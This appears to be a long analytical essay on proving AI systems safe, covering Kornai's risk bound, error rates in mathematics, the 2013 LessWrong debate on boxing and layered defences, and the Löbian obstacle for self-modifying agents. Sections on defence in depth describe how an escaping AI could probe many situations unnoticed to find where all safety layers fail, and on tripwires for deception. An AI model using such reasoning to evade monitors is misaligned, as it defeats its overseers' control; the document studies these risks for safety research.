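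Writing a high share of code does not mean that Claude is rewriting its own goals. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers that developers set by training, and nobody can yet reliably read a goal off those numbers. Yudkowsky's invariant had to be a precise statement about a program that its designers understood. In a draft of the chapter with the chip analogy, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies correctly, but engineers can build chips that multiply because they choose designs they can understand. Developers of today's models have not been able to choose designs this way because training produces the design.

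Automated updates pass through checks, but the checks don't prove that a change preserves the system's goals. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code and build on the versions that score well on software-engineering benchmarks. More generally, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) lists reward models (programs that score a system's behaviour), test suites and automated reviewers among the checks used to decide whether to accept an update.

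Moser and colleagues proved that no gate can always reach a decision, never accept a change that is not an improvement, and never reject one that is. They imagine a proposed program that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on itself. The program performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. The result also holds for gates that decide partly at random, as long as their error rate must stay below one in three. A gate that requires proof avoids the contradiction by rejecting every change it cannot prove to be good. Such a gate can be safe, but it rejects some good changes and so may slow progress.

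With limits on running time and on the number of proposals, a gate can at least choose correctly by a measured score. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. These errors all get through the same blind spot in the test, unlike Yudkowsky's rare, independent accidents, and each does a little more damage. When all the changes share a possible cause of error, the total risk is limited only if that cause is probably absent, and a test without blind spots is hard to find.

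Today's systems therefore fit the compounding argument only in part. They go through many successive changes, and the checks on those changes are imperfect. But they have no explicit goal that a theorem could show is preserved, and no routine for proving their rewrites safe. Developers can also often restore an earlier version, as Wu and colleagues note, though they can't recover the time and computing power already used. For now, many bad updates can therefore be reversed if someone notices them.

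## Kornai's calculation (2012): a risk target only proof could meet

Yudkowsky's compounding argument shows how small risks add up, but not how much total risk is acceptable. András Kornai, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, derived a limit on acceptable risk from a rule of safety engineering and concluded that only mathematical proof could meet it. Many people had been sceptical of Yudkowsky's wish for mathematical guarantees, and Kornai wanted to show why such guarantees were essential. He presented the argument in December 2012 at an Oxford conference on the risks of AGI. *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014) introduces the conference's papers.

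### From mass extinctions to a failure rate

Designers of radioactive equipment can reasonably keep its emissions several orders of magnitude below natural background radiation, so that the added danger is negligible next to the dangers people already live with. Kornai applied this rule to human extinction in *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), the journal version of his talk.

Kornai based his estimate of the natural background risk on the five great mass extinctions of the past half billion years, or about one every 10⁸ years. If the next one killed a billion people, that would average ten deaths a year, compared with about 500 from bees, wasps and hornets.

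Kornai then asked how often an AGI could cause disaster by "pushing the wrong button" per logical operation, a single step of a computation. A processor of the time performed about 10¹⁷ operations a year. He saw no clear ceiling on future speeds, so he assumed one operation per Planck time, an extremely short interval he treated as the physical limit, which he put at 10⁵⁶ operations a year. To be no more dangerous than the background risk, an AGI could fail at most once in 10⁸ × 10⁵⁶ = 10⁶⁴ operations. The 2012 version, excerpted in a LessWrong post also called *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gave the limit as 10⁻⁶³ per operation.

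The figure of 10⁻⁶⁴ only equals the background risk, but the rule requires a risk several orders of magnitude lower. Kornai did not specify this safety factor. A factor of 1,000 would lower the limit to 10⁻⁶⁷.

Most of the zeros come from the assumed speed. Kornai also seems to have made a mistake, because a Planck time of about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds allows only about 10⁵¹ operations a year.

| Assumed speed | Operations per year | Limit per operation | Limit per year |
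|---|---|---|---|
| Processor of 2012 | 10¹⁷ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| One operation per Planck time | 10⁵¹ | 10⁻⁵⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Kornai's figure | 10⁵⁶ | 10⁻⁶⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The yearly limit is the same in every row. One failure in 100 million years is roughly one in 10¹² hours, about 900 times stricter than the limit for a catastrophic failure in an aircraft. That is demanding, but much closer to targets that engineers already use.

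A limit per operation also assumes that every operation carries a separate risk. One LessWrong commenter objected to this, recalling an old analogy of Yudkowsky's about computer chips. Falling trees crush laptops far too often for any transistor to have a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁶³, but chips are still reliable because such an accident destroys all the transistors at once instead of adding a new risk for each. The objection is sound because, as with Yudkowsky's chain of rewrites, a risk from one shared cause counts only once. Unlike the limit per operation, the yearly limit allows for this.

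Another comment called Kornai's count of deaths "a gross mis-understanding" of why extinction matters, because it left out future generations. The count doesn't affect the figure of 10⁻⁶⁴, which depends on how often extinctions happen and how fast the AGI computes. But Kornai's comparison treats the two disasters as equally bad, even though his natural extinction kills a billion people and leaves billions to rebuild, while an AGI might leave nobody. Counting the lost future would therefore require a stricter limit. The discussion also included a suggestion that better estimates of the background risk, perhaps including human-made dangers other than AI, might instead allow an AGI to be a few orders of magnitude riskier.

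### Precision is not reliability

Kornai next compared his limit with the precision of physics. In 2012 he wrote that the best physical measurements are precise to one part in 10¹⁷. In the journal version, he wrote that physicists know one property of the electron to about one part in 10¹², most physical constants to nine or ten digits, and the strength of gravity to only four. Each further digit takes at least two decades, so going from ten digits to 64 would take more than a thousand years. Kornai concluded that no physical safeguard could close a gap of over 50 orders of magnitude and that only mathematics could meet the limit.

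This step confuses precision, which is how closely a value is known, with failure rate, which is how often something goes wrong. A device can fail extremely rarely even if nobody knows its properties to many digits. In the earlier pressure-vessel example, strength exceeded load by three standard deviations on average. If it exceeded load by 17 standard deviations, the chance of a burst would be below 10⁻⁶⁴ under the same bell curves, even if the engineer knew the strength and load to only two digits.

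Such a result is unreliable because nobody has evidence that the bell curve holds so far from the average. A hidden defect in the steel is much more likely than one in 10⁶⁴. Kornai was right that physical engineering can't give assurance at that level, but the reason is that the model may be wrong, and a proof about a physical machine also depends on a model.

Kornai's conclusion still partly holds at the yearly limit. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ a year with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 million years of operation without a failure, by the rule used for aircraft software. The builders of an AGI would therefore need an argument that goes beyond test results. That argument could include proofs, but the calculation does not require it to consist only of proofs.

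### How often mathematicians are wrong

Kornai accepted that mathematics can contain errors. In 1873 William Shanks calculated π to 707 places, but only the first 527 were correct. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map, stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. In 1947 a team led by the physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga found a mistake in a calculation published in 1939, after first making the same mistake themselves. In 2007 physicists discovered errors in 2 of the 47 integrals used to calculate a published value for a property of the electron.

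Kornai counted three such errors in reasoning and assumed that mathematicians and physicists had published at most three million papers. He concluded that at least one paper in a million contains an error. This minimum is very low because it counts only the errors he had described.

The essayist Gwern collected higher guesses in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*. One mathematician thought about 1 per cent of papers in his field were seriously flawed, and another guessed an error rate of about a third. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviewed new mathematics, reportedly said perhaps half the proofs were wrong, although most of the results were true. These figures are anecdotal, as Gwern acknowledges, but even the lowest is 10,000 times Kornai's floor.

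Boas's remark matters for safety because an AI with a flawed safety proof may still be safe. When editors prepared the collected papers of David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, they found many errors. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting them and repaired all but one paper without major changes to the theorems. Kempe's theorem also turned out to be true. Mathematicians seem to have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them properly.

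This sense is unlikely to extend to a theorem about AI. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suspected that it works only in the fields where mathematicians have trained it, and he saw no comparable "nose for truth" in risk assessment. Nobody has long experience of seeing which claims about superintelligent machines turn out to be true.

### A proof that people can check

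Kornai's remedy was to rely only on simple proofs, and he contrasted two results about mathematical groups. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. By Sylow's first theorem, if a power of a prime number divides the size of a finite group, the group has a subgroup (a group made up of some or all of its operations) of exactly that size. Since 8, or 2³, divides 24, eight of the cube's rotations must form a group of their own.

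The other result is the classification of the finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians worked on the proof, which is scattered over some 20,000 pages. Kornai estimated that at most a couple of hundred people, most of them contributors, could judge it, and that at least a thousand times as many could judge Sylow's theorem. Two people wrote a computer-checkable proof of Sylow's theorem in two weeks, using 350 lines. Fifteen people, many working part-time, took six years to do the same for a theorem of intermediate difficulty. Its original proof filled 255 pages, and the computer-checkable version ran to about 170,000 lines.

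Kornai imagined a superior intelligence offering a bet to people who believe a theorem. They enter a room with everyone they can persuade to join them and press a button. If the proof is sound, each person gets $100, and if not, they all die. He expected few people to accept the bet on the classification of finite simple groups, but thought most people who knew the proof of Sylow's theorem would consider a bet on it an easy $100.

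The bet separates the two theorems, but it doesn't measure confidence anywhere near 10⁻⁶⁴. Someone who values their life at $10 million should accept it once they think the chance of an error is below one in 100,000.

In 2012 Kornai concluded that a proof of an AI's Friendliness must be "short enough to be verifiable by humans". He thought it unwise to let safety depend on the four-colour theorem, because people could not check its proof without a computer. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was willing to trust a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps.

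Random hardware faults give some support to Kornai's caution. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* describes a calculation that ran for 77 hours in 64 gigabytes of memory, long enough to expect about 40 memory errors. But others repeated it about five times and got identical results. Repetition works well against random faults, so the better reason for a short proof is that people can look for mistakes in the checking program's rules or in the statement it checks.

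In the journal version, Kornai also proposed what to prove. The philosopher Alan Gewirth had argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must value their own freedom and well-being, and so, to be consistent, must respect those of every other such agent. Kornai wanted to turn this argument into a formal proof that would bind any AGI able to reason.

Gewirth's argument fills 380 pages, and even an outline takes 60, so it is not as simple as Sylow's theorem. Philosophers also dispute it. A harder problem is that an AGI could accept a moral theorem and still act against it, as people often do, whereas no machine can build a group that violates Sylow's theorem.

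Kornai recognised this difficulty and also saw that an AGI might not regard humans as agents. He hoped for a further theorem showing that reasoners who reject Gewirth's conclusion are at a disadvantage, so that more capable AGIs would restrain the immoral ones. He called these ideas speculative. Without that theorem, his proof would establish what an AGI ought to do but would not guarantee that the AGI does it.

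### The chance that the argument is wrong

Four years before Kornai's talk, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, had explained why very small calculated risks deserve suspicion. A report can give only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

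Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in 1,000, that possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, making the total about a thousand times higher than reported. Ord and colleagues thought a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw was probably optimistic. They cited a 2007 estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that biomedical journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received the scrutiny given to the top ones.

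The same calculation applies to an AGI with a safety proof. If the chance that the proof is wrong is 10⁻⁶, Kornai's own floor, and we assume a 1 per cent chance of disaster when it is wrong, the risk is 10⁻⁸. That is 55 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁶³. Proving a stronger conclusion would not help, because all of this risk comes from the case where the proof is wrong.

However, the gap of 55 orders of magnitude comes partly from comparing different units. The 10⁻⁸ is the risk over the AGI's whole life, while 10⁻⁶³ is the limit for one operation. Kornai's yearly limit is also 10⁻⁸, so the AGI would just meet it, without a safety factor, even if all the risk fell in a single year. With a more realistic 1 per cent chance that the proof is wrong, the risk is one in 10,000, equal to the natural background risk over 10,000 years.

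Kornai could reply that a proof as simple as Sylow's is far more reliable than the average paper. He wrote that "we are absolutely certain" about Sylow's theorem and put the chance that everyone is deluded about such simple mathematics at far below one in 10⁶⁴. One LessWrong commenter thought this "not a good sign in a paper about risk analysis". Another said that if their confidence in any two claims differed by 63 orders of magnitude, they would know they were overconfident about something. If eight billion people had each made one judgement a second since the Big Bang, they would have made about 3 × 10²⁷ judgements, far too few to show that anyone's error rate is as low as one in 10⁶⁴.

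A simple proof also rules out only some mistakes. Ord and colleagues divided mistakes into those in the background theory, in the model of the particular case, and in the calculation. A short, well-checked proof protects mainly against mistakes in the calculation. The proof of binary search was also short, but its model of the machine's integers was wrong.

Physicists had a similar problem with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One safety analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 per cent chance that the argument contained a mistake.

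The analysis had a gap because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and still found a very low risk, below 10⁻¹² per year. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist gave a spoken estimate below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a later machine, the Large Hadron Collider, though that figure is open to the same doubt.

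Any argument that a risk is small may be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argued that independent arguments can make up for each other's flaws. The main safety paper for the Large Hadron Collider combined three such arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and similar black holes from natural collisions would then be noticeable. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones from natural collisions would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

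Two proofs that an AI is safe would not be independent if they relied on the same specification, because a mistake in it would undermine both. A second argument of a different kind would therefore add more assurance than checking the same proof again.

### The price of caution

One LessWrong commenter objected that too much caution can itself increase risk, and called the demand for a humanly checkable proof "naive and unrealistic". Kornai's rule does not account for this objection, because it compares the risk from an AGI with the natural background risk and leaves out any harm the AGI might prevent.

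Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year from war and engineered diseases, and that a safe AGI would remove it. Waiting ten years for a better proof then adds a risk of one in 1,000. If the proof lowers the AGI's own risk from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, waiting is much safer. If the AGI's risk is already one in 10,000, waiting adds ten times as much risk as even a perfect proof could remove. Yudkowsky had made this kind of comparison in 2001, when he allowed for the danger of waiting. The comparison gives a much looser limit than 10⁻⁸ a year, but it requires an estimate of how dangerous the AGI is without the proof, and nobody had one.

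## The 2013 dispute over partial safety and layers of defence

A month after Kornai's talk, LessWrong contributors Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala questioned whether there was time to wait for a proof. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013), they argued that the Singularity Institute would probably finish its theory of Friendly AI too late, and that the world also needed cruder safety measures. Yudkowsky replied, partly with his argument about a billion self-modifications. Gwern, the essayist who had collected mathematicians' errors, defended layers of protection in the same discussion.

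### Sixteen per cent against ten

Fox and Sotala expected the first AGI to be "heuristic", meaning built by combining imperfect methods that seemed to work, without a single underlying theory. Their example was OpenCog, an AGI project of the time. They thought a team that could use any such method, without having to make it safe, would overtake a team that had to complete a theory first. They therefore wanted safety measures suited to heuristic AI, such as tools for confining it while it was still weak.

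They thought the institute would need the same measures for its own AI, because any working program would depart from the mathematical ideal and the proof of its Friendliness might be wrong.

To compare the strategies, they gave the theory a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, though they doubted that complete safety exists. They preferred a strategy with a 40 per cent chance of producing a measure that was 40 per cent likely to keep people safe. This gives the partial measure a 16 per cent chance of success (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 10 per cent for the theory. Neither chance is high enough for a regulator to license a reactor, but someone with only these two options should choose the higher one.

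Fox and Sotala allowed for one exception. If the first AGI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after it was built, the theory might be the only hope, even if it was unlikely to succeed. They doubted that anyone could be so sure, and remarked that when people say intuitively that they are 99 per cent sure, the real figure is more like 70.

But a 70 per cent chance of an explosion is already enough to reverse their comparison, if the partial measure can work only when there is no explosion and the theory can work either way. The partial measure's overall chance of success then falls to 0.3 × 16 per cent, or 4.8 per cent, less than half the theory's 10 per cent. The two strategies break even when the chance of an explosion is 37.5 per cent.

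The numbers better support pursuing both strategies, as Fox and Sotala recommended. Even at 4.8 per cent, the partial measure would raise the total chance of safety from 10 to about 14 per cent, if the strategies succeed or fail independently and do not compete for staff. But the institute had very few researchers, and Fox and Sotala conceded that it might do best to concentrate on the theory, since nobody else was working on it. One commenter advised the institute to spend little on other safeguards until it began to build an AGI, because academic and commercial researchers were already developing most of them.

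Another commenter pointed out that safety measures for other people's AI are useless if those people don't care enough to install them. The 40 per cent chance of success therefore has to account for whether they can be persuaded to use the measures, as well as whether the measures work.

### What a stricter standard reveals

Yudkowsky complained that Fox and Sotala were attacking a straw man, because the institute was not seeking perfect safety. He objected mainly to their estimate for the partial measure. He had met many people who thought their ideas had a 40 per cent chance of working, and he was sure those ideas had no chance.

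He thought people who were content with a 40 per cent chance of success overestimated it because they never worked through the design in enough detail to find the flaw that made failure nearly certain. His example was risks that accumulate over many self-modifications. He compared adding safety to an AI that was not designed for it with making Google Maps play chess using its route-finding algorithm. He advised researchers to pick one subproblem and look for a solution they could know was correct, because he thought only this kind of work develops skill.

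This claim is about how researchers learn, and it leaves open how much risk they should accept. The two sides were fairly close on that question. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a failure probability "less than 1", which is a very loose target. Another reply, written on the institute's behalf, granted that "100% proofs of Friendliness aren't possible" and said the institute expected to need several layers of safety, both technical and social. Someone willing to accept a 60 per cent risk of failure can still insist on a strict standard of design because they fear the true risk is close to 100 per cent.

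In the discussion of Fox and Sotala's post, a research assistant in cryptography who sided with Yudkowsky described a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false. A student discovered the error only by trying to implement the theorem. The story supports Yudkowsky's view that detailed work exposes errors that a general impression misses. It also counts against relying on proof, since the reviewers had accepted the theorem.

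Yudkowsky's claim therefore supports detailed work in general more than proof. Rasmussen's team found the check-valve problem in one of the two reactors they studied by tracing failures part by part, without proving a theorem. Close examination might also lower the 10 per cent that Fox and Sotala gave the theory. One commenter found Yudkowsky's pessimism about partial measures plausible but was not convinced that anyone could build an AI with well-designed goals, or that such an AI would be safe enough to justify building it.

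Yudkowsky also asked readers to take much on trust. He referred to his own analysis of the problem, and a commenter inclined to agree with him asked whether it was public. Still, a reader did not have to be sure he was right. If there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that partial measures are worthless, their 16 per cent falls below the theory's 10 per cent, just as it does with the chance of an explosion.

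### Two fallible layers or one

When someone asked what the backup plan was if a proof was wrong, Gwern recommended defence in depth. One layer might be "boxing", or confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a few controlled channels. Triggers in the box could signal that the AI was doing something dangerous. Gwern accepted that any layer might fail, as Yudkowsky had demonstrated for boxing, but hoped that the layers together would work better than any one alone.

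Yudkowsky called boxing "stupid" because he understood it as a person matching wits with a possibly hostile superhuman mind over a text channel. Another commenter expected such a mind to predict people so well that it could trick them into revealing where the triggers were, even if they did not consciously know. If so, anyone who relied on triggers might as well not use a box.

Gwern answered that an AI that has to get past layers A and B is less likely to succeed than one that has to get past A alone, unless the two layers always fail together or adding B makes A weaker. The other commenter accepted this but expected a superhuman AI to defeat every layer through a single weakness that people had never thought of, so he regarded perfect correlation between the layers' failures as "a virtual certainty". Gwern objected that this credited the AI with magical powers, and dropped the argument.

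Suppose there are three layers, and each fails one time in ten. The chance that all three fail depends on how many of the failures have a common cause, the share that reactor analysts call beta:

| Share of each layer's failures with a common cause | Chance that all three layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| 10 per cent | about 0.011 |
| 50 per cent | about 0.05 |
| All | 0.1 |

When the common cause accounts for 10 per cent of each layer's failures, it contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the total failure probability, and three separate failures contribute 0.09³, or about 0.0007. The total is about eleven times what it would be if the layers were independent, but still only about a ninth of the failure probability of a single layer. Gwern's claim holds in every row except the last, where the extra layers add no protection.

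But three layers can be better than one and still not be good enough. The commenter who doubted that anyone could build an AI with well-designed goals thought Gwern's point was true but "entirely beside" Yudkowsky's. The commenter took Yudkowsky to be asking whether any set of layers could make it reasonable to build an AI with badly designed goals. A risk of 0.011 would be a great improvement if people were going to build the AI anyway, but a poor reason to build one if they could wait. Confidence in the layers might also persuade some people not to wait.

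Layers of defence also do little against mistakes that look like success. One commenter asked how layers could catch a subtle error in an AI's goals that left humanity with a tenth of the good it might have had. Gwern suggested limiting the damage by designing the AI to leave the Earth alone. The commenter objected that an AI indifferent to the Earth would destroy it as a side effect of other projects, while one that blocked all contact between the Earth and the rest of the universe would trap humanity here for good, even if the AI was otherwise a success. Gwern's suggestion is a small example of the problem Yudkowsky had described, in which a safeguard sounds reasonable until someone tries to specify it.

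### An opponent that searches

The beta factor was designed for accidents, such as a flood that happens to reach the generators. An AI trying to escape might deliberately look for conditions in which every layer fails.

Suppose the three layers fail independently, each in one situation out of ten. All three then fail together in one situation in 1,000. A random accident has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in such a situation, but an AI that can try 1,000 random situations unnoticed has a 63 per cent chance of finding one, and with 5,000 tries its chance is over 99 per cent. The AI can therefore get past all three layers even if their weaknesses have no common cause, by searching until it finds a situation where they coincide.

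It therefore matters whether people notice the failed attempts. If the first failure leads to a shutdown, the AI gets only one try, and its chance of success is again one in 1,000. An AI that could predict every layer accurately would not need to experiment, since it could search for a way out in its own reasoning and act only once. This possibility worried Gwern's opponent.

But accurate prediction requires information as well as intelligence. An AI might learn a lot about its guards by talking to them, and much less about a circuit breaker that nobody has described to it. "A virtual certainty" therefore seems too strong for layers that work in very different ways and whose details the AI cannot observe. Gwern's opponent could reply that people are bad at judging what they have revealed, though neither of them could test this without a superhuman AI.

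Computer security was the closest existing field, since its opponents are intelligent too. Another commenter in the same discussion explained that cryptographers design a cipher to resist known attacks, then add a few more rounds of scrambling in the hope of stopping the next few. The extra rounds are a safety margin against intelligent opponents, but those opponents are human, so as a group they are no cleverer than the defenders. The commenter also warned that in cryptography there is no second chance once a key is exposed.

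The dispute over layers also depended on how fast AI would improve. A commenter who defended Fox and Sotala's post said the two sides agreed that a heuristic AI could not stay Friendly through an intelligence explosion. They disagreed about whether an explosion would inevitably follow soon after the first AGI. If capability rises slowly, developers can test their layers on each slightly stronger system and repair the ones that begin to fail. Fox and Sotala hoped that early AGIs might even help with the safety research. If capability rises suddenly, the AI could exceed what any of the layers can handle. The jump would then be a common cause of failure, even for layers that had failed independently in every earlier test.

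### Alarms as a reason to stop

Yudkowsky accepted some safeguards, but as "fallback strategies rather than core strategies". He described a tripwire that would stop the AI when it formed the goal of deceiving its programmers, before it began searching for a way to do so. For warning signs that nobody could yet express in code, he wanted people to watch the AI and halt it if something looked wrong.

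He thought a tripwire could make people safer only by warning them early enough to abandon an unsafe approach. He called it suicidal to fix the fault that had triggered the tripwire and then declare the AI back on track. In 2001 he had set a similar rule for breeding AIs by mutation.

A hypothetical example shows why this rule makes sense. Suppose an alarm detects nine out of ten unsafe AIs and never goes off for a safe one. A team keeps rebuilding its AI until the alarm stays silent. If the team's method produces a safe AI half the time, the final AI has a 91 per cent chance of being safe. If the method produces a safe AI only one time in 100, the chance is 9 per cent. Each time the alarm goes off, it becomes more likely that the method is bad.

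A team that repairs the AI instead of rebuilding it may do worse, because its repairs may remove the signs that the alarm detects without fixing the fault. But engineers often learn from an alarm what went wrong and fix it properly. Yudkowsky's rule is most convincing when nobody understands the AI well enough to tell a real repair from a cosmetic one.

A tripwire also has to survive the AI's self-modification, which Yudkowsky regarded as a hard open problem. As with the brake on self-improvement he proposed in 2001, the AI's goals would have to favour keeping it, so the tripwire would depend partly on the theory it was supposed to back up.

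### Layers in current practice

AI companies now openly rely on layers of defence. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles online by July 2025, says that probably no single measure will make AI safe. The company combines several kinds of safety training with monitoring and information security, and cites aerospace and nuclear power as models. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth.

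In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also says that it used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden step, and now sees it as a point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, though the company cautions that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, doubted that the layers are as separate as this strategy requires. They compared one technique that fails one time in 100 with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail only one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, they fail ten times as often as the single technique. They then listed seven techniques for keeping an AI's behaviour in line with human intentions, and judged which of seven conditions could make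 each one fail. The techniques that are easiest to apply to today's models shared almost all their weaknesses, largely because they depend on the same training method.

Dung and Mai called their theoretical analysis exploratory, and it does not measure how often the techniques fail together. They still preferred layering techniques to relying on any single one, and concluded that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it fails more often.

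One of their seven conditions was an extreme or sudden rise in capability, which they thought could defeat at least four of the techniques. In September 2026 OpenAI published an essay whose author strongly expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The author also thought systems in the next few years were likely to bring capability jumps at least as large as recent ones.

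## The Löbian obstacle: what the proof programme worked on

A theorem that an AI will keep its goals through every rewrite has to be about a specific AI. No such AI existed, so the people who wanted the theorem began with mathematical models of agents. They needed decision theory to describe exactly how an agent chooses, because building its own successor is one of its choices, and mathematical logic to describe what one agent can prove about another. After MIRI turned to full-time technical research in 2013, it worked mainly in these two fields and called the programme "Agent Foundations".

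Textbook decision theory treats an agent as standing outside the world it reasons about. The agent lists its options, estimates what would follow from each, and picks the best. But a self-modifying AI is a program inside that world, and other programs may read its code and predict it. It may also have to judge a successor that it cannot simulate because the successor thinks faster. MIRI called judging such a successor "Vingean reflection", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that people cannot predict what a much smarter mind will do.

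In their 2013 draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that acts only on proof cannot, in the obvious way, approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, even though such a successor ought to be the easiest to judge. They called agents that can approve such successors "tiling" agents, because the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

### Löb's theorem

Suppose an AI runs a pressure vessel and moves a valve only after proving that the move is safe. It constructs its proofs in a formal system S, which contains ordinary arithmetic and an accurate model of the vessel. The AI considers handing over to a faster program that obeys the same rule and also uses S. The natural argument for doing so has three steps:

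1. The successor will move a valve only after proving in S that the move is safe.
2. Whatever S can prove safe is safe.
3. So the successor will make only safe moves.

An engineer who trusts S would accept this argument. But the AI has to carry it out inside S, where step 2 is not available because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Under this theorem, if S can prove "if P is provable in S, then P is true", then S can already prove P.

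If S could prove step 2 for every possible move, it could prove that if sealing the relief valve is provably safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, S could then prove that sealing the valve is safe. It could prove the same of every other action that would burst the vessel. A system with an accurate model proves none of these actions safe, so it cannot prove step 2 for every possible move.

The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence, which Gödel had shown how to construct in arithmetic. Let L be the sentence "If S can prove L, then P", and assume that S can prove "If S can prove P, then P".

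- Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the assumption, P is then true.
- So if L has a proof, P is true. But that is L itself, and S has just proved it. L therefore has a proof, S can verify this, and P follows.

The argument works for any statement P and needs very little from S, mainly the ability to combine proofs and to recognise its own. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard formal models of knowledge and belief have matching features, so they become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. The obstacle is therefore not limited to machines that reason in arithmetic. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. It offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

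The AI could still approve a successor if it had checked every move the successor might make. But then the successor could do only what the AI had already worked out, so there would be little point in building it.

### Three generations

One remedy is to give the parent a stronger system than the child. Let S₁ be S plus the axiom that whatever S proves safe is safe, and let S₂ be S₁ plus the same axiom about S₁. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because each axiom concerns a weaker system.

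| Generation | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that reasons in |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | S₂ | S₁ |
| Parent | S₁ | S |
| Child | S | only something weaker than S |

The grandparent can approve the parent because it knows that the parent will act only on proofs in S₁, and it has an axiom that such proofs are reliable. The parent approves building the child in the same way, using its axiom that proofs in S are reliable. The child may operate the valves as well as its grandparent did, since proofs about valves probably need nothing beyond S, but it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

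An AI meant to rewrite itself a billion times would have to start with a billion added axioms and give one up at each rewrite. Its descendants would become weaker at judging successors when they were supposed to become more capable.

The limit that Moser and colleagues proved for checks on self-updates does not apply to a gate that requires proof, but the Löbian obstacle does. Without some further device, such a gate rejects every successor that reasons as strongly as the original, including a harmless copy.

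### Ways round the obstacle

Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem with MIRI, proposed a method called "parametric polymorphism", named after the programming term for code that works for any value of some parameter. The AI proves that the vessel will be safe for the next κ steps, rather than for ever, where κ is an unspecified whole number. The system has an extra axiom that if it can prove a statement about κ, and κ is at least one, then the statement is true of κ − 1.

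The parent can now prove that handing over is safe for κ steps, as its own rule requires. The handover takes one step, and the vessel is safe during that step. The successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and by the axiom such a proof ensures safety for κ − 1 steps, which brings the total to κ. The successor has the same axioms and the same unspecified κ, so it can approve a successor of its own in the same way. People who trust the system can conclude that no step will ever be unsafe, because the argument works for every value of κ.

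The method suits goals that an agent can check one step at a time, such as keeping the pressure below a limit, better than goals such as "empty the tank some day". MIRI's researchers had found that an agent that trusts its successors too much may leave such a job to the next agent, which does the same, so the job never gets done.

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, described a class of environments in which some proof-based agents can approve successors like themselves. These environments are causal graphs (diagrams of which events influence which) with a specific structure, and the agent must be able to prove some basic properties of its environment. Nobody has such a proof about a real factory or the world outside it. In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a related technique into HOL, a working theorem prover, but this required strong extra assumptions about infinite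 sets.

In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász tried replacing proof with probability. They looked for a way to assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about the probabilities themselves. One such sentence is "The probability of this sentence is below one half." If a reasoner gives it 0.3 and knows that exactly, the sentence is certainly true, so its probability should be 1. If the reasoner gives it 0.7, still knowing the exact value, the sentence is certainly false, so its probability should be 0.

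Their solution, called probabilistic reflection, lets the reasoner know its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never exactly. The reasoner then gives the sentence a probability of 0.5. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not whether it is below 0.5, so neither contradiction arises. The four proved that such an assignment exists, but their proof gives no way to calculate it, and one LessWrong commenter called the result "about as uncomputable as possible". The result also left open how an agent should use these probabilities to decide whether to build a successor.

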